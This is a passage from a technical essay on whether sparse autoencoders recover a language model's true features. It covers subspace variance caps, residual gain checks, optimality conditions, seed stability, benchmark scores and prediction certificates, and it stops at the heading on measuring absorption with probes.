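The repair greatly loosens the cap, because κ cannot exceed the variance of the least variable feature. One feature that is active on 1 input in 1,024 raises the cap to at least 9.1 for all the others. It is better to keep the original formula and replace Var(zᵢ) with the part of that variance that the other coefficients cannot linearly predict. For an ordinary parent in Plascencia's data with one rare child, at a constant strength of 1.5, the cap then rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. If the coefficients of two features are always in a fixed ratio, each predicts the other exactly, and neither feature has a cap.

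The observer can't measure these correlations without already having the coefficients. Existing theory is also weakest on these correlations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that classical dictionary learning needs well-spread supports, while a network's features co-occur. Levine poses the open problem of determining when every minimiser of the L1 objective recovers the true directions despite correlated supports, and when it merges co-occurring ones.

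Var(zᵢ) is unknown too. If the coefficients are uncorrelated, the largest variance of the activations in any direction is an upper limit on it, but the cap needs a lower limit. An observer who knew the feature's direction wouldn't need the cap, since they could compute ‖Qvᵢ‖² directly. The cap is best applied to all features above a certain variance. With ε² = 0.02, any uncorrelated feature with a variance of at least 0.2 has at most a tenth of its squared length outside U. At a strength of 1.5, this covers features active on between about a tenth and nine tenths of inputs. It excludes most rare features, and there may be a great many of them.

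### What one more atom would gain

A rare feature adds little to the average variance, but it can leave a long residual whenever it is active. Suppose a feature is active on 1 in 1,024 inputs and half of its squared length lies outside U. At strength 1.5, it adds only about 0.001 to ε², but the residual is about 1.06 long on the inputs where the feature is active. A typical residual is 0.14 long when ε² is 0.02.

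To find such cases, the observer can use the earlier formula for how much a new atom lowers the training loss. In Plascencia's convention, which halves the squared error, giving a candidate atom v perpendicular to U a coefficient c ≥ 0 changes the loss on a residual r from ½‖r‖² to

½‖r − cv‖² + λc = ½‖r‖² − c(v·r − λ) + ½c²

The threshold for v·r is therefore λ instead of λ/2. Above it, the best c lowers the loss by

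½(v·r − λ)²

The atom is therefore worth activating only if r points close enough to v. Since v·r equals ‖r‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, that angle must be less than arccos(λ/‖r‖). The directions that satisfy this form a cone around v, which we call the atom's firing cap for residuals of that length. With λ = 0.1:

| Length of residual | Half-angle of firing cap | Gain if the atom points exactly along the residual |
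|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | none | 0 |
| 0.11 | 25° | 0.00005 |
| 0.1414 | 45° | 0.00086 |
| 0.2 | 60° | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 78° | 0.08 |
| 1 | 84° | 0.405 |

A long residual can activate almost any atom that has a positive dot product with it. In 768 dimensions, a residual of length 1 activates about 45 out of 16,384 random atoms. Activation is therefore weak evidence of a feature's direction, and the size of the gain is more informative.

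A penalty on the number of active atoms gives a different threshold. *HiPACE (2026)* considers child features that share a parent's direction and differ from it by a residual of length α. If the parent's atom is fixed and the squared error is not halved, using an atom for a child's residual lowers the loss when α² exceeds λ, however many children are active. The half-angle is then arccos(√λ/‖r‖).

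For a related purpose, *Beyond a Bag of Features (2026)* uses a fixed angular tolerance to decide when an inactive atom's encoder direction is effectively perpendicular to the activation. The paper calls the threshold pragmatic and notes that the geometry strictly applies to vectors of length one, whereas real activations vary in length.

### Reading the residuals

The average gain over all inputs provides another limit on ‖Qvᵢ‖. Suppose that no direction outside U has an average gain above g, and that feature i is active on a fraction p of inputs at strength z. On those inputs the feature contributes z‖Qvᵢ‖ to the residual along its own direction. If everything else contributes zero or more on average there, then

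½p(z‖Qvᵢ‖ − λ)² ≤ g

whenever z‖Qvᵢ‖ exceeds λ. (The gain curves upwards, so ups and downs in the other contributions can only raise its average.) With p = 1/1,024, z = 1.5, λ = 0.1 and g = 0.00001, the squared length outside U is at most 0.026. The total-variance cap for the same feature was 9.1.

Searching every direction for the largest gain is hard, but an observer can compute an upper bound. The observer shortens every residual by λ, setting those shorter than λ to zero, and then averages the squares of the shortened residuals' components along each direction. No atom's average gain can exceed half the largest such average, which can be computed as an eigenvalue of a matrix. The bound works well when most residuals are shorter than λ. With ordinary noise in hundreds of dimensions, most residuals will be much longer than λ, so shortening them hardly lowers the bound.

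If the observer instead finds a large gain, with many long residuals in one narrow cap, then U omits a direction that recurs in the activations, and one more atom would reconstruct them better. The observer still can't conclude that the direction belongs to a single feature, because two features with perpendicular residuals that are always active at equal strength leave residuals halfway between their directions, just as a single feature in that direction would.

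Even if the strengths of two combined features vary independently, the residuals may not show that there are two. If both strengths vary between 1 and 2, the residuals spread over a wedge reaching 18° to either side of the midpoint, and a single feature with a little noise could have the same spread. Only a much narrower spread would be evidence against independently varying strengths, and it would still allow a combination with a fixed ratio. The residuals therefore leave the same ambiguity between the nested and exclusive stories.

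The calculation should use the projection residual Qx, not the SAE's reconstruction error. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show why in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a feature fills a plane and the SAE has two perpendicular atoms that span it. The L1 penalty shrinks each active coefficient by λ, which leaves a residual of length √2λ along a diagonal between the atoms. A third atom on that diagonal has an inner product of 1.41λ with the residual, which is above the threshold, so adding it would lower the loss even though the first two atoms already span the plane. Shrinkage can therefore look like a missing feature in the SAE's reconstruction error. The projection residual is zero here because projecting onto U involves no penalty.

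### Rotating the dictionary inside the subspace

Suppose U is the span of 24 atoms that match 24 perpendicular features exactly. Rotating the atoms together inside U doesn't change their span, so Qx for each activation x, ε², and the gain outside U all stay the same. But a random rotation lowers a typical feature's best cosine from 1 to about 0.45.

The algebra is simple for perpendicular atoms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models? (2026)* splits the squared error of any code c into two parts,

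‖x − x̂‖² = ‖(coordinates of x along the atoms) − c‖² + ‖Qx‖²

and the second part does not depend on c. So the variance check would give the same result if the encoder returned random codes. It can certify that a feature lies mostly inside U, provided its premises hold, but it can't certify that any atom points along the feature or is active when the feature is. The gain check outside U has the same limits.

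A sparsity penalty does distinguish between rotations, because some allow smaller codes. With 24 perpendicular features that occur one at a time, the true atoms need one coefficient per input, while randomly rotated atoms need many. But an observer who relies on the penalty to choose a rotation must again assume that the sparsest dictionary is the true one, which was false in the nested example.

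### Optimality as a check

The observer can at least check whether an SAE is optimal for its own objective, without assuming anything about where the activations came from. The gain formula gives a condition on the codes. At the best code for a given activation, the inner product with the reconstruction error is exactly λ for every active atom and at most λ for every inactive one.

In the first section's worked example, the encoder missed feature 2 on the activation (2.4, 0.8) and left an error of (0, 0.8). The inner product of this error with feature 2's atom is 0.64. If λ is below 0.64, the condition fails, and the observer learns without any ground truth that the encoder's support omits an atom worth activating.

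An observer can also check each atom j by averaging the reconstruction error vectors over all inputs, weighting each by the atom's coefficient on that input. Unless this average is zero or points along the atom, turning the atom slightly would reduce the total reconstruction error.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives stricter conditions on how atoms relate to one another. The analysis covers an idealised SAE with a decoder bias, non-negative codes and an encoder that always finds the best code. One condition concerns the inputs on which atom j is inactive. For each of these inputs, the rescaled code lists every other atom's coefficient divided by that atom's average coefficient over the whole dataset, minus 1, so an inactive atom gets −1. Some weighted average of these rescaled codes must equal the list of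 cosines between atom j and the other atoms, with the signs reversed.

The reason for this condition is that atoms with similar directions explain similar data. If two such atoms are never inactive together, the SAE can lower its loss by partly merging them without making any coefficient negative. Independent sparse features pass easily because each still covers its full range while the others are inactive. Mutually exclusive categories also pass if their directions are perpendicular, or if all the categories are absent together at least half the time, whatever the angles between them.

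When features are nested, the true dictionary fails the check. Its atoms, v₁ and v₂, are perpendicular, so the child's rescaled coefficient must average 0 over the inputs where the parent is inactive. But the child is always inactive on those inputs, so its coefficient is always −1. The absorbing pair, v₁ and u, has a cosine of 0.71, so the required average is −0.71. The pair can pass because while either atom is inactive, the other is sometimes inactive, at −1, and sometimes active, at a positive value. The child turns on only while the parent is active, whereas Dorrell writes that an optimal feature "will never turn on only while another is active".

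In the nested case, an SAE that recovered both features perfectly would fail the check, and one that absorbed the parent would pass. The condition is also only local, meaning that no small change to the solution lowers the loss, so a pass would not rule out the absorbing local minima described earlier.

The check may be more useful for finding inputs on which an SAE should not be trusted. Dorrell found that real SAEs pass on the dataset they were trained on and fail increasingly as the test data become more distant from it. A failure on new data shows that the dictionary is no longer optimal for those activations, whatever their true features are.

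Adding atoms doesn't make a dictionary's optimality better evidence that it has recovered the model's features. Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, dictionary learning assigns one to every separate ray of data (a direction at any positive strength). No finite dataset can rule out this explanation, which has one feature per activation. Analyzing this limit as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global, requires up to N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N activations, or about 500 billion for a million.

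### Features that occupy several dimensions

Subspace checks do not fix directions inside U. This is a weakness if each feature is a single direction, as assumed so far, but not for some features that span several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, colours, ages and temperatures on curved shapes in a few dimensions. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly. A circle in a plane has no preferred pair of axes, so the plane is all that a dictionary of directions could recover. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, SAEs trained from different seeds may then differ and be equally valid.

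The variance cap also applies to a feature that occupies a plane, but it limits the plane's two axes together. Suppose a feature moves around a circle of radius 1.5, visits all parts of it equally and is active on 1 input in 32. Its variance along each of two perpendicular unit axes of the plane is 0.035. If it is uncorrelated with the other features and ε² is 0.02, the squared lengths of the parts of the two axes that lie outside U add up to at most 0.57, out of a possible 2. This sum is the same whichever pair of perpendicular axes the observer picks.

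The gain check is easier to misread. Suppose the seven days of the week are spaced 51° apart on a circle outside U. With λ = 0.1 and residuals of length 0.11, the firing caps have a half-angle of 25° and don't overlap, so the observer finds seven separate clusters and might report seven features. With residuals of length 0.2, the half-angle is 60°, and an atom pointing along Tuesday would also be active on Monday and Wednesday.

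Trained SAEs may well split such features into pieces. A code that can use only one atom at a time needs 16 atoms to reconstruct every point of a circle to within a tenth of its radius, even with negative coefficients allowed. If the code can use two at a time, two atoms are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that, for a feature that fills part of a D-dimensional subspace and a code limited to k < D atoms at a time, the number of atoms needed grows at least as fast as (t/ε)^((D − k)/k), where t is the feature's strength and ε is here the permitted error.

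They also propose an SAE whose units are learned subspaces instead of single directions. They prove that, in an idealised case with one feature, the best solution is a single group that recovers the feature's subspace. On Mistral-7B, one of these groups contained the months as a complete ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, the design reduced absorption but worsened reconstruction.

An ordinary SAE can also represent such a feature with a group of atoms. Bhalla and colleagues define an SAE as capturing the feature if one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point of the feature to within a chosen error. They prove that an idealised decoder captures the feature if k atoms span its k-dimensional subspace, the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1) and the reconstruction error is small. The same coherence limit made sparse codes unique in the previous section.

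On synthetic data with 512 atoms in 128 dimensions, the SAE captured each shape best when its codes used about four atoms, the true sparsity. When codes used fewer, the SAE split each shape across unrelated groups. When they used many more, several redundant atoms responded to each point and lost their specificity. Even then, Bhalla and colleagues could recover the groups afterwards by looking at which atoms tended to be active together or apart.

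An observer can directly test part of this definition for a concept they can vary. Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentence templates and changed only one word, such as the day or the colour, so that most of the variation in the activations came from the concept. An observer can take U to be the span of a group of atoms and measure how much of that variation falls outside it. They don't need to estimate Var(zᵢ), because they can use the total variation across the template instead. They can then check the codes to see whether the same atoms stay active for every day of the week. The result applies only to sentences in the template, because the same atoms may be active for other reasons elsewhere.

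## Why reconstruction and stability do not fill the gap

Subspace checks can't show whether the atoms inside the subspace are the right ones. Researchers judge SAEs mostly by scores that can be computed without knowing the true features: how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how few atoms it uses, whether retraining produces the same atoms, and whether the language model still predicts text well from the reconstructions. An SAE can do well on any of these and still recover few features.

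### Reconstruction

Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation. A high value means that the SAE reconstructs the directions that account for a large share of the variance, but it is weak evidence about rare features, which account for very little of it.

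*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the connection on synthetic data in 100 dimensions, with 3,200 independent features and about 20 active at a time. Each SAE matched the data, with 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active at a time. The study compared four SAE designs. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. Matryoshka trains nested subsets of the atoms to each reconstruct the activation.

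In the more realistic version of the data, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the rest.

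Unequal frequencies only partly explain the poor recovery. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost none. BatchTopK had an atom with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The paper suggests that TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it strictly limits how many atoms each input can activate.

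Reconstruction can be nearly perfect even when recovery is poor. Plascencia's 200 SAEs, described earlier, came from an experiment that Levine specified in advance. The data are noiseless sums of about eight features, or about four when every feature belongs to a nested pair. The runs cover ten combinations of nesting, L1 penalty and dictionary size, with 20 random starts each. Full recovery requires each of the 256 features to have its own atom, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two.

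In every setting, the autoencoders left less than 0.2% of the variance unexplained on average, but no run came close to recovering all the features. Across all 200 runs, only 0.42% of the features had a matching atom. The codes were far too dense, with about 75 to 123 atoms active on a typical input. Because the space has only 64 dimensions, that many atoms can reconstruct almost any activation, whatever their directions.

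Doubling the number of training updates in the best-aligned setting with 256 atoms raised the typical best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. In one setting, doubling the number of atoms to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. The study used a single random dictionary and the basic L1 design, so other designs may do better on the same data.

A single dominant direction can also inflate explained variance. If this direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, then the share of variance that the SAE misses in all other directions is the total missed share divided by 1 − w. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The second figure is more informative, and an observer can compute it.

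### Near-random atoms on real activations

Nobody can count the recovered features in a real model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that training had little chance to improve. A "frozen decoder" SAE keeps its random initial atoms and trains only the encoder. A "frozen encoder" SAE keeps its random encoder weights and trains the rest. A "soft-frozen decoder" SAE can move each atom, but only up to 37° from its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

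The soft-frozen SAE can't align well with most directions. If its atoms start in uniformly random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of the 73,728 atoms typically starts with a cosine of about 0.1 to a given feature. Rotating that atom by 37° can raise the cosine to at most 0.68.

The soft-frozen SAEs nevertheless scored close to fully trained ones:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
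|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In automated interpretability, one language model describes when an atom is active, and another uses the description to predict the atom's activity on new text. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few atoms can predict a labelled concept such as sentiment. Causal editing changes coefficients to alter one fact in the model's output, such as a city's country, without altering others.

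The fully frozen versions did worse on some scores. With a frozen decoder, explained variance was 0.58 and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the atoms therefore helps, but most of the benefit does not require moving them far from random directions.

The two frozen-decoder designs still train their encoders freely, so their atoms may activate on meaningful inputs even though their directions are almost arbitrary. Their results mainly show that these scores are poor evidence of direction recovery. The frozen-encoder design tests more directly whether atoms activate on meaningful inputs. Its encoder weights were random, yet about 30% of its atoms had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. With tens of thousands of atoms, some will respond to a recognisable concept by chance.

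Some benchmark scores even move in the wrong direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined two scores that measure how removing atoms affects classifiers. With 500 atoms removed, both scores fell as training on Gemma 2 2B progressed. On synthetic data, one of them was negatively correlated with true feature recovery when many atoms were removed. The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but it separated variants of the same design poorly. The paper also notes that a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

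### Sparsity

A low average number of active atoms, often called L0, rules out dense codes like those in Plascencia's experiment. But if L0 is set below the number of features that are actually active, training favors mixing those features.

In the earlier example where v₁ alone, v₂ alone and the two together were equally common, a small L1 penalty kept the best two atoms close to the features. Suppose instead that the code may use only one atom at a time. The correct atoms reconstruct v₁ and v₂ exactly but lose half of v₁ + v₂, for an average squared error of 0.33. If the second atom tilts 32° from v₂ towards v₁, it reconstructs v₂ slightly worse and v₁ + v₂ much better, and the average error falls to 0.13.

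Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) showed the same effect in trained SAEs. They used five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time, and made the first feature likely to occur with each of the others. An SAE that averaged two active atoms learned all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active atoms on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, the added component was negative. Because training began at the correct solution, a poor starting point can't explain the error.

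In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. With only five active atoms allowed, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct atoms had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity. At any limit below the true number of active features, the correct SAE would look worse on such a plot than the incorrect one. Setting the limit too high, at 18, also produced mixed atoms, although many others stayed correct.

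An observer doesn't know the true number of active features. To estimate it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs with different limits and compute a decoder-projection score for each:

1. Subtract the decoder's offset from each activation in a batch of b inputs.
2. Take the dot product of every resulting vector with every atom.
3. Sort all the products from largest to smallest.
4. Report the value at position n × b, where n is well above any plausible number of active atoms. About half the total number of atoms works well in practice.

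The reasoning is that most atoms should be irrelevant to a given input. If each atom aligns with a single feature and features are nearly perpendicular, an irrelevant atom's dot product with the input is close to zero. An atom that mixes several features has a larger dot product whenever any of them is present, so a high score is a sign of mixing.

On the 50-feature data, the score was lowest when the limit on active atoms was at its true value of 11. The true value isn't known for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but for both models the score rose sharply once the limit fell below about 200. Performance on sparse probing also peaked near 200. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100 active atoms, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. They don't regard the score as a perfect guide, because it was almost flat over a wide range in one Gemma layer and doesn't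 always rise when too many atoms are active.

The score also assumes that features are nearly perpendicular, which was exactly true in the synthetic tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest the average cosine between atoms as an alternative. In the nested example, this average is 0 for v₁ and v₂, and 0.71 for the absorbing pair, v₁ and u. Choosing the pair with the lower average gives v₁ and v₂, which is correct in the nested story but wrong in the exclusive one.

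### Agreement between training runs

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed changes its starting weights and sometimes the order of the training data. If the atoms change with the seed, they can't all be properties of the language model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched atoms one to one between runs. They counted an atom as shared if its decoder direction and encoder row both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same atom in the other run. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 atoms, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 atoms, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's atoms appeared in none of the other eight.

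Agreement between runs increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries and more active atoms. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Some of the unshared atoms had clear and accurate descriptions, so another run may not find an atom even if it is interpretable.

Disagreement between runs is informative even when the features are unknown. If two atoms each have a cosine of at least 0.922 with the same feature, their cosine with each other is at least 0.7. So if an atom in run A has no counterpart at 0.7 in run B, either run B missed the feature that the atom matches, or the atom doesn't match any feature at 0.922 or above. Even if every atom in both Llama SAEs matched a real feature that closely, each run would have missed many of the features that the other found.

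Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each atom is to reappear in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, and compared decoder directions alone, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most atoms reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, which may be due to the looser test as well as the different model and SAE size.

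The unstable atoms were active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions little, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable atoms for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency.

The unstable atoms spanned similar subspaces from run to run, so they were not simply noise. In a synthetic test with features confined to a few dimensions, SAEs likewise recovered the features' subspace but not the individual features. Different runs can choose different atoms within the same subspace, an ambiguity that the subspace checks left open.

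Delisle and Tan found that the atoms with the largest effects can be the least stable. They ranked atoms by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random. The atoms responsible for this instability jointly reconstruct the dominant direction, which an SAE can do exactly in infinitely many ways. Removing that direction before training raised agreement on the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

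This need not contradict the finding that stable atoms matter most, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed large groups of atoms. Delisle and Tan found the reversal only at the very top of the ranking, and across all atoms they found a weak positive correlation between importance and stability.

### Why agreement proves less than disagreement

Runs that differ only in their seeds use the same data, architecture, sparsity limit and training objective. Comparing them can reveal errors that vary with the seed but not errors that all the runs share.

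In the nested example, runs that all reached the lowest L1 loss would agree perfectly on the absorbing pair. The same applies to an SAE that allows too few active atoms, because mixing features lowers its loss.

Two SAEs can also match under the usual threshold of 0.7 when only one of them is right. Suppose one SAE has atoms and encoder rows along v₁ and v₂, and the other is the absorbing SAE from the earlier example, which has atoms v₁ and u and encoder rows v₁ − v₂ and √2v₂. The matched pairs have decoder cosines of 1 and 0.71 and encoder cosines of 0.71 and 1. All four exceed 0.7, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count both atoms as shared, although the parent's atom is active on all of the parent's inputs in the first SAE and on half of them in the absorbing SAE.

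An objective can increase agreement without making the atoms easier to interpret. Delisle and Tan's L1 penalty made GPT-2's top 50 atoms agree between seeds, but 73% of those atoms still pointed partly along the dominant direction, compared with 94% without the penalty. Across the whole SAE, the penalty raised the number of such atoms from 65 to 1,307. These atoms may be real features that point partly along that direction, but agreement between seeds can't show whether they are.

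Researchers can also select for stability directly. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and used them to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. This is a useful way to get a reproducible dictionary, but any bias common to the original runs would pass into it.

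SAEs can also agree because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google had used the same seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection. They warn that an earlier success in matching atoms between neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed.

### Changing the data or the input

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on several smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million activations from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. It counted how many atoms in each smaller-data SAE had a close match, in both encoder and decoder, in the 500-million-activation SAE.

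| Training activations | Shared atoms, BatchTopK | Shared atoms, ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The smaller SAE runs reconstructed almost as well as the full run. Anyone who stopped adding data when reconstruction levelled off would therefore stop long before the atoms settled.

A weaker kind of agreement appeared much sooner. At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder of a BatchTopK atom matched the same atom in the other SAE 67% of the time, although the average cosine between matched atoms was only 0.45. Shared starting weights may explain some of this agreement. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the atom has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had been initialized independently.

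These comparisons concern atoms, but SAEs with similar atoms can still activate them on different inputs, as Nelson and colleagues' retrained SAEs did.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* kept the SAE fixed and examined how the set of active atoms changed when the input changed slightly. If atoms represent separate properties, changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" should add atoms for the colour and keep those for the shovel. Sufficiently wide SAEs came close to this on synthetic data. On real models, adding compatible adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the atoms that had been active on the noun, and more adjectives switched off more atoms.

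The language model may itself represent a yellow shovel differently, so this doesn't prove that the SAE made a mistake. In the middle layers of one small Gemma model, about 60% of the lost atoms had been detectable in earlier layers. Most of these had encoder outputs on the noun that were near zero rather than strongly negative, so a small change in the activation could have turned them off. But anyone who reads the active atoms as a list of properties would wrongly conclude that a yellow shovel lacks some properties of a shovel.

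### Certificates for predictions

One recent method does provide a certificate in the strict sense, though for a different property. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, test whether an SAE preserves enough information for a language model to keep predicting text. They call this predictive faithfulness, and their procedure needs no known features:

1. At one layer, replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, keeping only the k largest coefficients, and run the remaining layers as usual. The result is called the proxy.
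2. On a calibration set, list every atom that appears among the k largest coefficients. A restricted proxy may use only the atoms in this pool.
3. On N new text sequences, measure the restricted proxy's prediction loss, the average difference in loss between the original model and the unrestricted proxy, and how often an input needs an atom outside the pool.
4. Combine these measurements into an upper limit on the original model's expected loss.
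5. Compare the limit with the loss from guessing uniformly among all the tokens in the vocabulary.

The loss is in bits per token. To keep it bounded, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction equally with a uniform guess, which confines the loss to a range of width Δ, about 15.6 bits for GPT-2. Let L be the model's expected loss, L′ the restricted proxy's, D the average absolute difference between the model and the unrestricted proxy, and η the probability that an input needs an atom outside the pool. Then

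L ≤ L′ + D + Δη

The model's loss exceeds the unrestricted proxy's by at most D on average. The two proxies can differ only when an input needs an atom outside the pool, and then by at most Δ.

The observer has only sample averages of these quantities, so the certificate adds a margin for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to add

2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

For GPT-2 with 2,000 sequences and 95% confidence, the margin was about 1.5 bits. The resulting limit was 9.18 bits, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. For a late layer of Llama 3 8B, the limit with 5,008 sequences was 8.24 bits, compared with 16.97 for uniform guessing.

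Measuring Llama's loss directly, without an SAE, gave a limit of 5.59 bits, which is better than either figure. The calculation through the SAE is meant to test whether its reconstructions are good enough to support any useful limit.

Llama's layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 failed the test. Even with unlimited test data, the limit would have stayed between 17.05 and 26.29 bits, worse than uniform guessing. Part of this failure may come from the test, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients even if the SAE was trained with a different rule. Layers 20 and above passed, and in GPT-2 the choice of layer made much less difference.

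The standard for passing is low. At layer 20, the unrestricted proxy's most likely next token matched the original model's only 36% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that their certificate doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of individual atoms.

Even the strictest limit would leave the same gap. In the nested example, the correct pair of atoms and the absorbing pair both reconstruct every activation exactly. If the code may use two atoms and the calibration set includes both kinds of activation, D and η are zero for either SAE and the proxy's loss equals the model's, so both SAEs receive the same certificate.

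## Auditing a real model without a list of true features

A language model comes with no list of its features, so an auditor has to compare an SAE with substitutes for that list. Each substitute rests on an assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, the audit can reject a good atom or accept a bad one.

### Four substitutes

| Substitute | What the auditor assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
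| Probe direction | The labelled examples differ only in the property, and the model uses the probe's direction | The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property |
| Supervised dictionary (one direction per labelled value) | The model represents the attributes that the auditor chose | The model may divide up the task differently |
| Token embedding (the vector for a word before the first layer) | The layer still represents the word along that vector | Later layers may use another direction |
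| Planted feature | SAEs treat natural features like planted ones | Natural features may be rarer or nested |

Examples with different labels often differ in other ways too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* studied atoms that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. The researchers inserted a few words associated with each atom into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the atoms became active. An auditor who used only the original labels would have concluded that many of these atoms detected reasoning, when they were detecting words.

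In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used 61 labelled tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and found the single atom whose encoder output best predicted the label for each task. They acknowledge that this relies on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". The test also uses the encoder's output before TopK selects the active atoms, so an atom could score well without ever being active.

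### Comparing SAEs with supervised dictionaries

An SAE can be useful even if none of its atoms matches a labelled attribute. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) therefore compares what an SAE and a supervised dictionary can do, without requiring their directions to agree. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

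The supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. Adding the directions for a sentence's three attribute values to the overall average gives a reconstruction of its activation.

Makelov and colleagues first tested whether the reconstructions contain the information needed to predict the correct name. They replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how strongly the model still predicted that name. They also ran the reverse test, replacing activations with the average activation plus the reconstruction error. Basic SAEs trained on these sentences did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

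The next test was to change one attribute and leave the others alone. To change the answer from John to Mary, the supervised dictionary subtracts one direction and adds another, so each SAE could remove one atom and add one. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same word as it did with an activation from a real sentence containing the new name. Basic SAEs were much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, and so did gated SAEs, which choose the active atoms separately from their strengths, though to a lesser extent.

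These SAEs controlled the model best when the researchers chose atoms by how close they brought the activation to its target, regardless of what the atoms meant. Choosing atoms that matched the attribute's label worked less well. Good control is therefore weak evidence that an atom corresponds to the attribute.

An edit can also succeed trivially. An SAE with about 100,000 atoms could have one for every combination of names and order. Swapping one atom would then replace the whole activation, so the researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

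The choice of attributes limits the comparison. Makelov and colleagues chose theirs because earlier work had found that GPT-2 uses them, and the alternatives they tried did no better. Few tasks have been studied enough to choose attributes this way. Even for this task, they note that "multiple good solutions may exist", so an SAE that differs from the supervised dictionary isn't necessarily wrong.

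The same caution applies to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which labelled sentences by pairs of grammatical position and word, such as "actor" as the subject. The atoms of TopK SAEs tracked these pairs less well than the atoms of SAEs trained with the labels. The paper notes that this is expected, because the TopK SAEs were trained without the labels.

### Measuring absorption with probes

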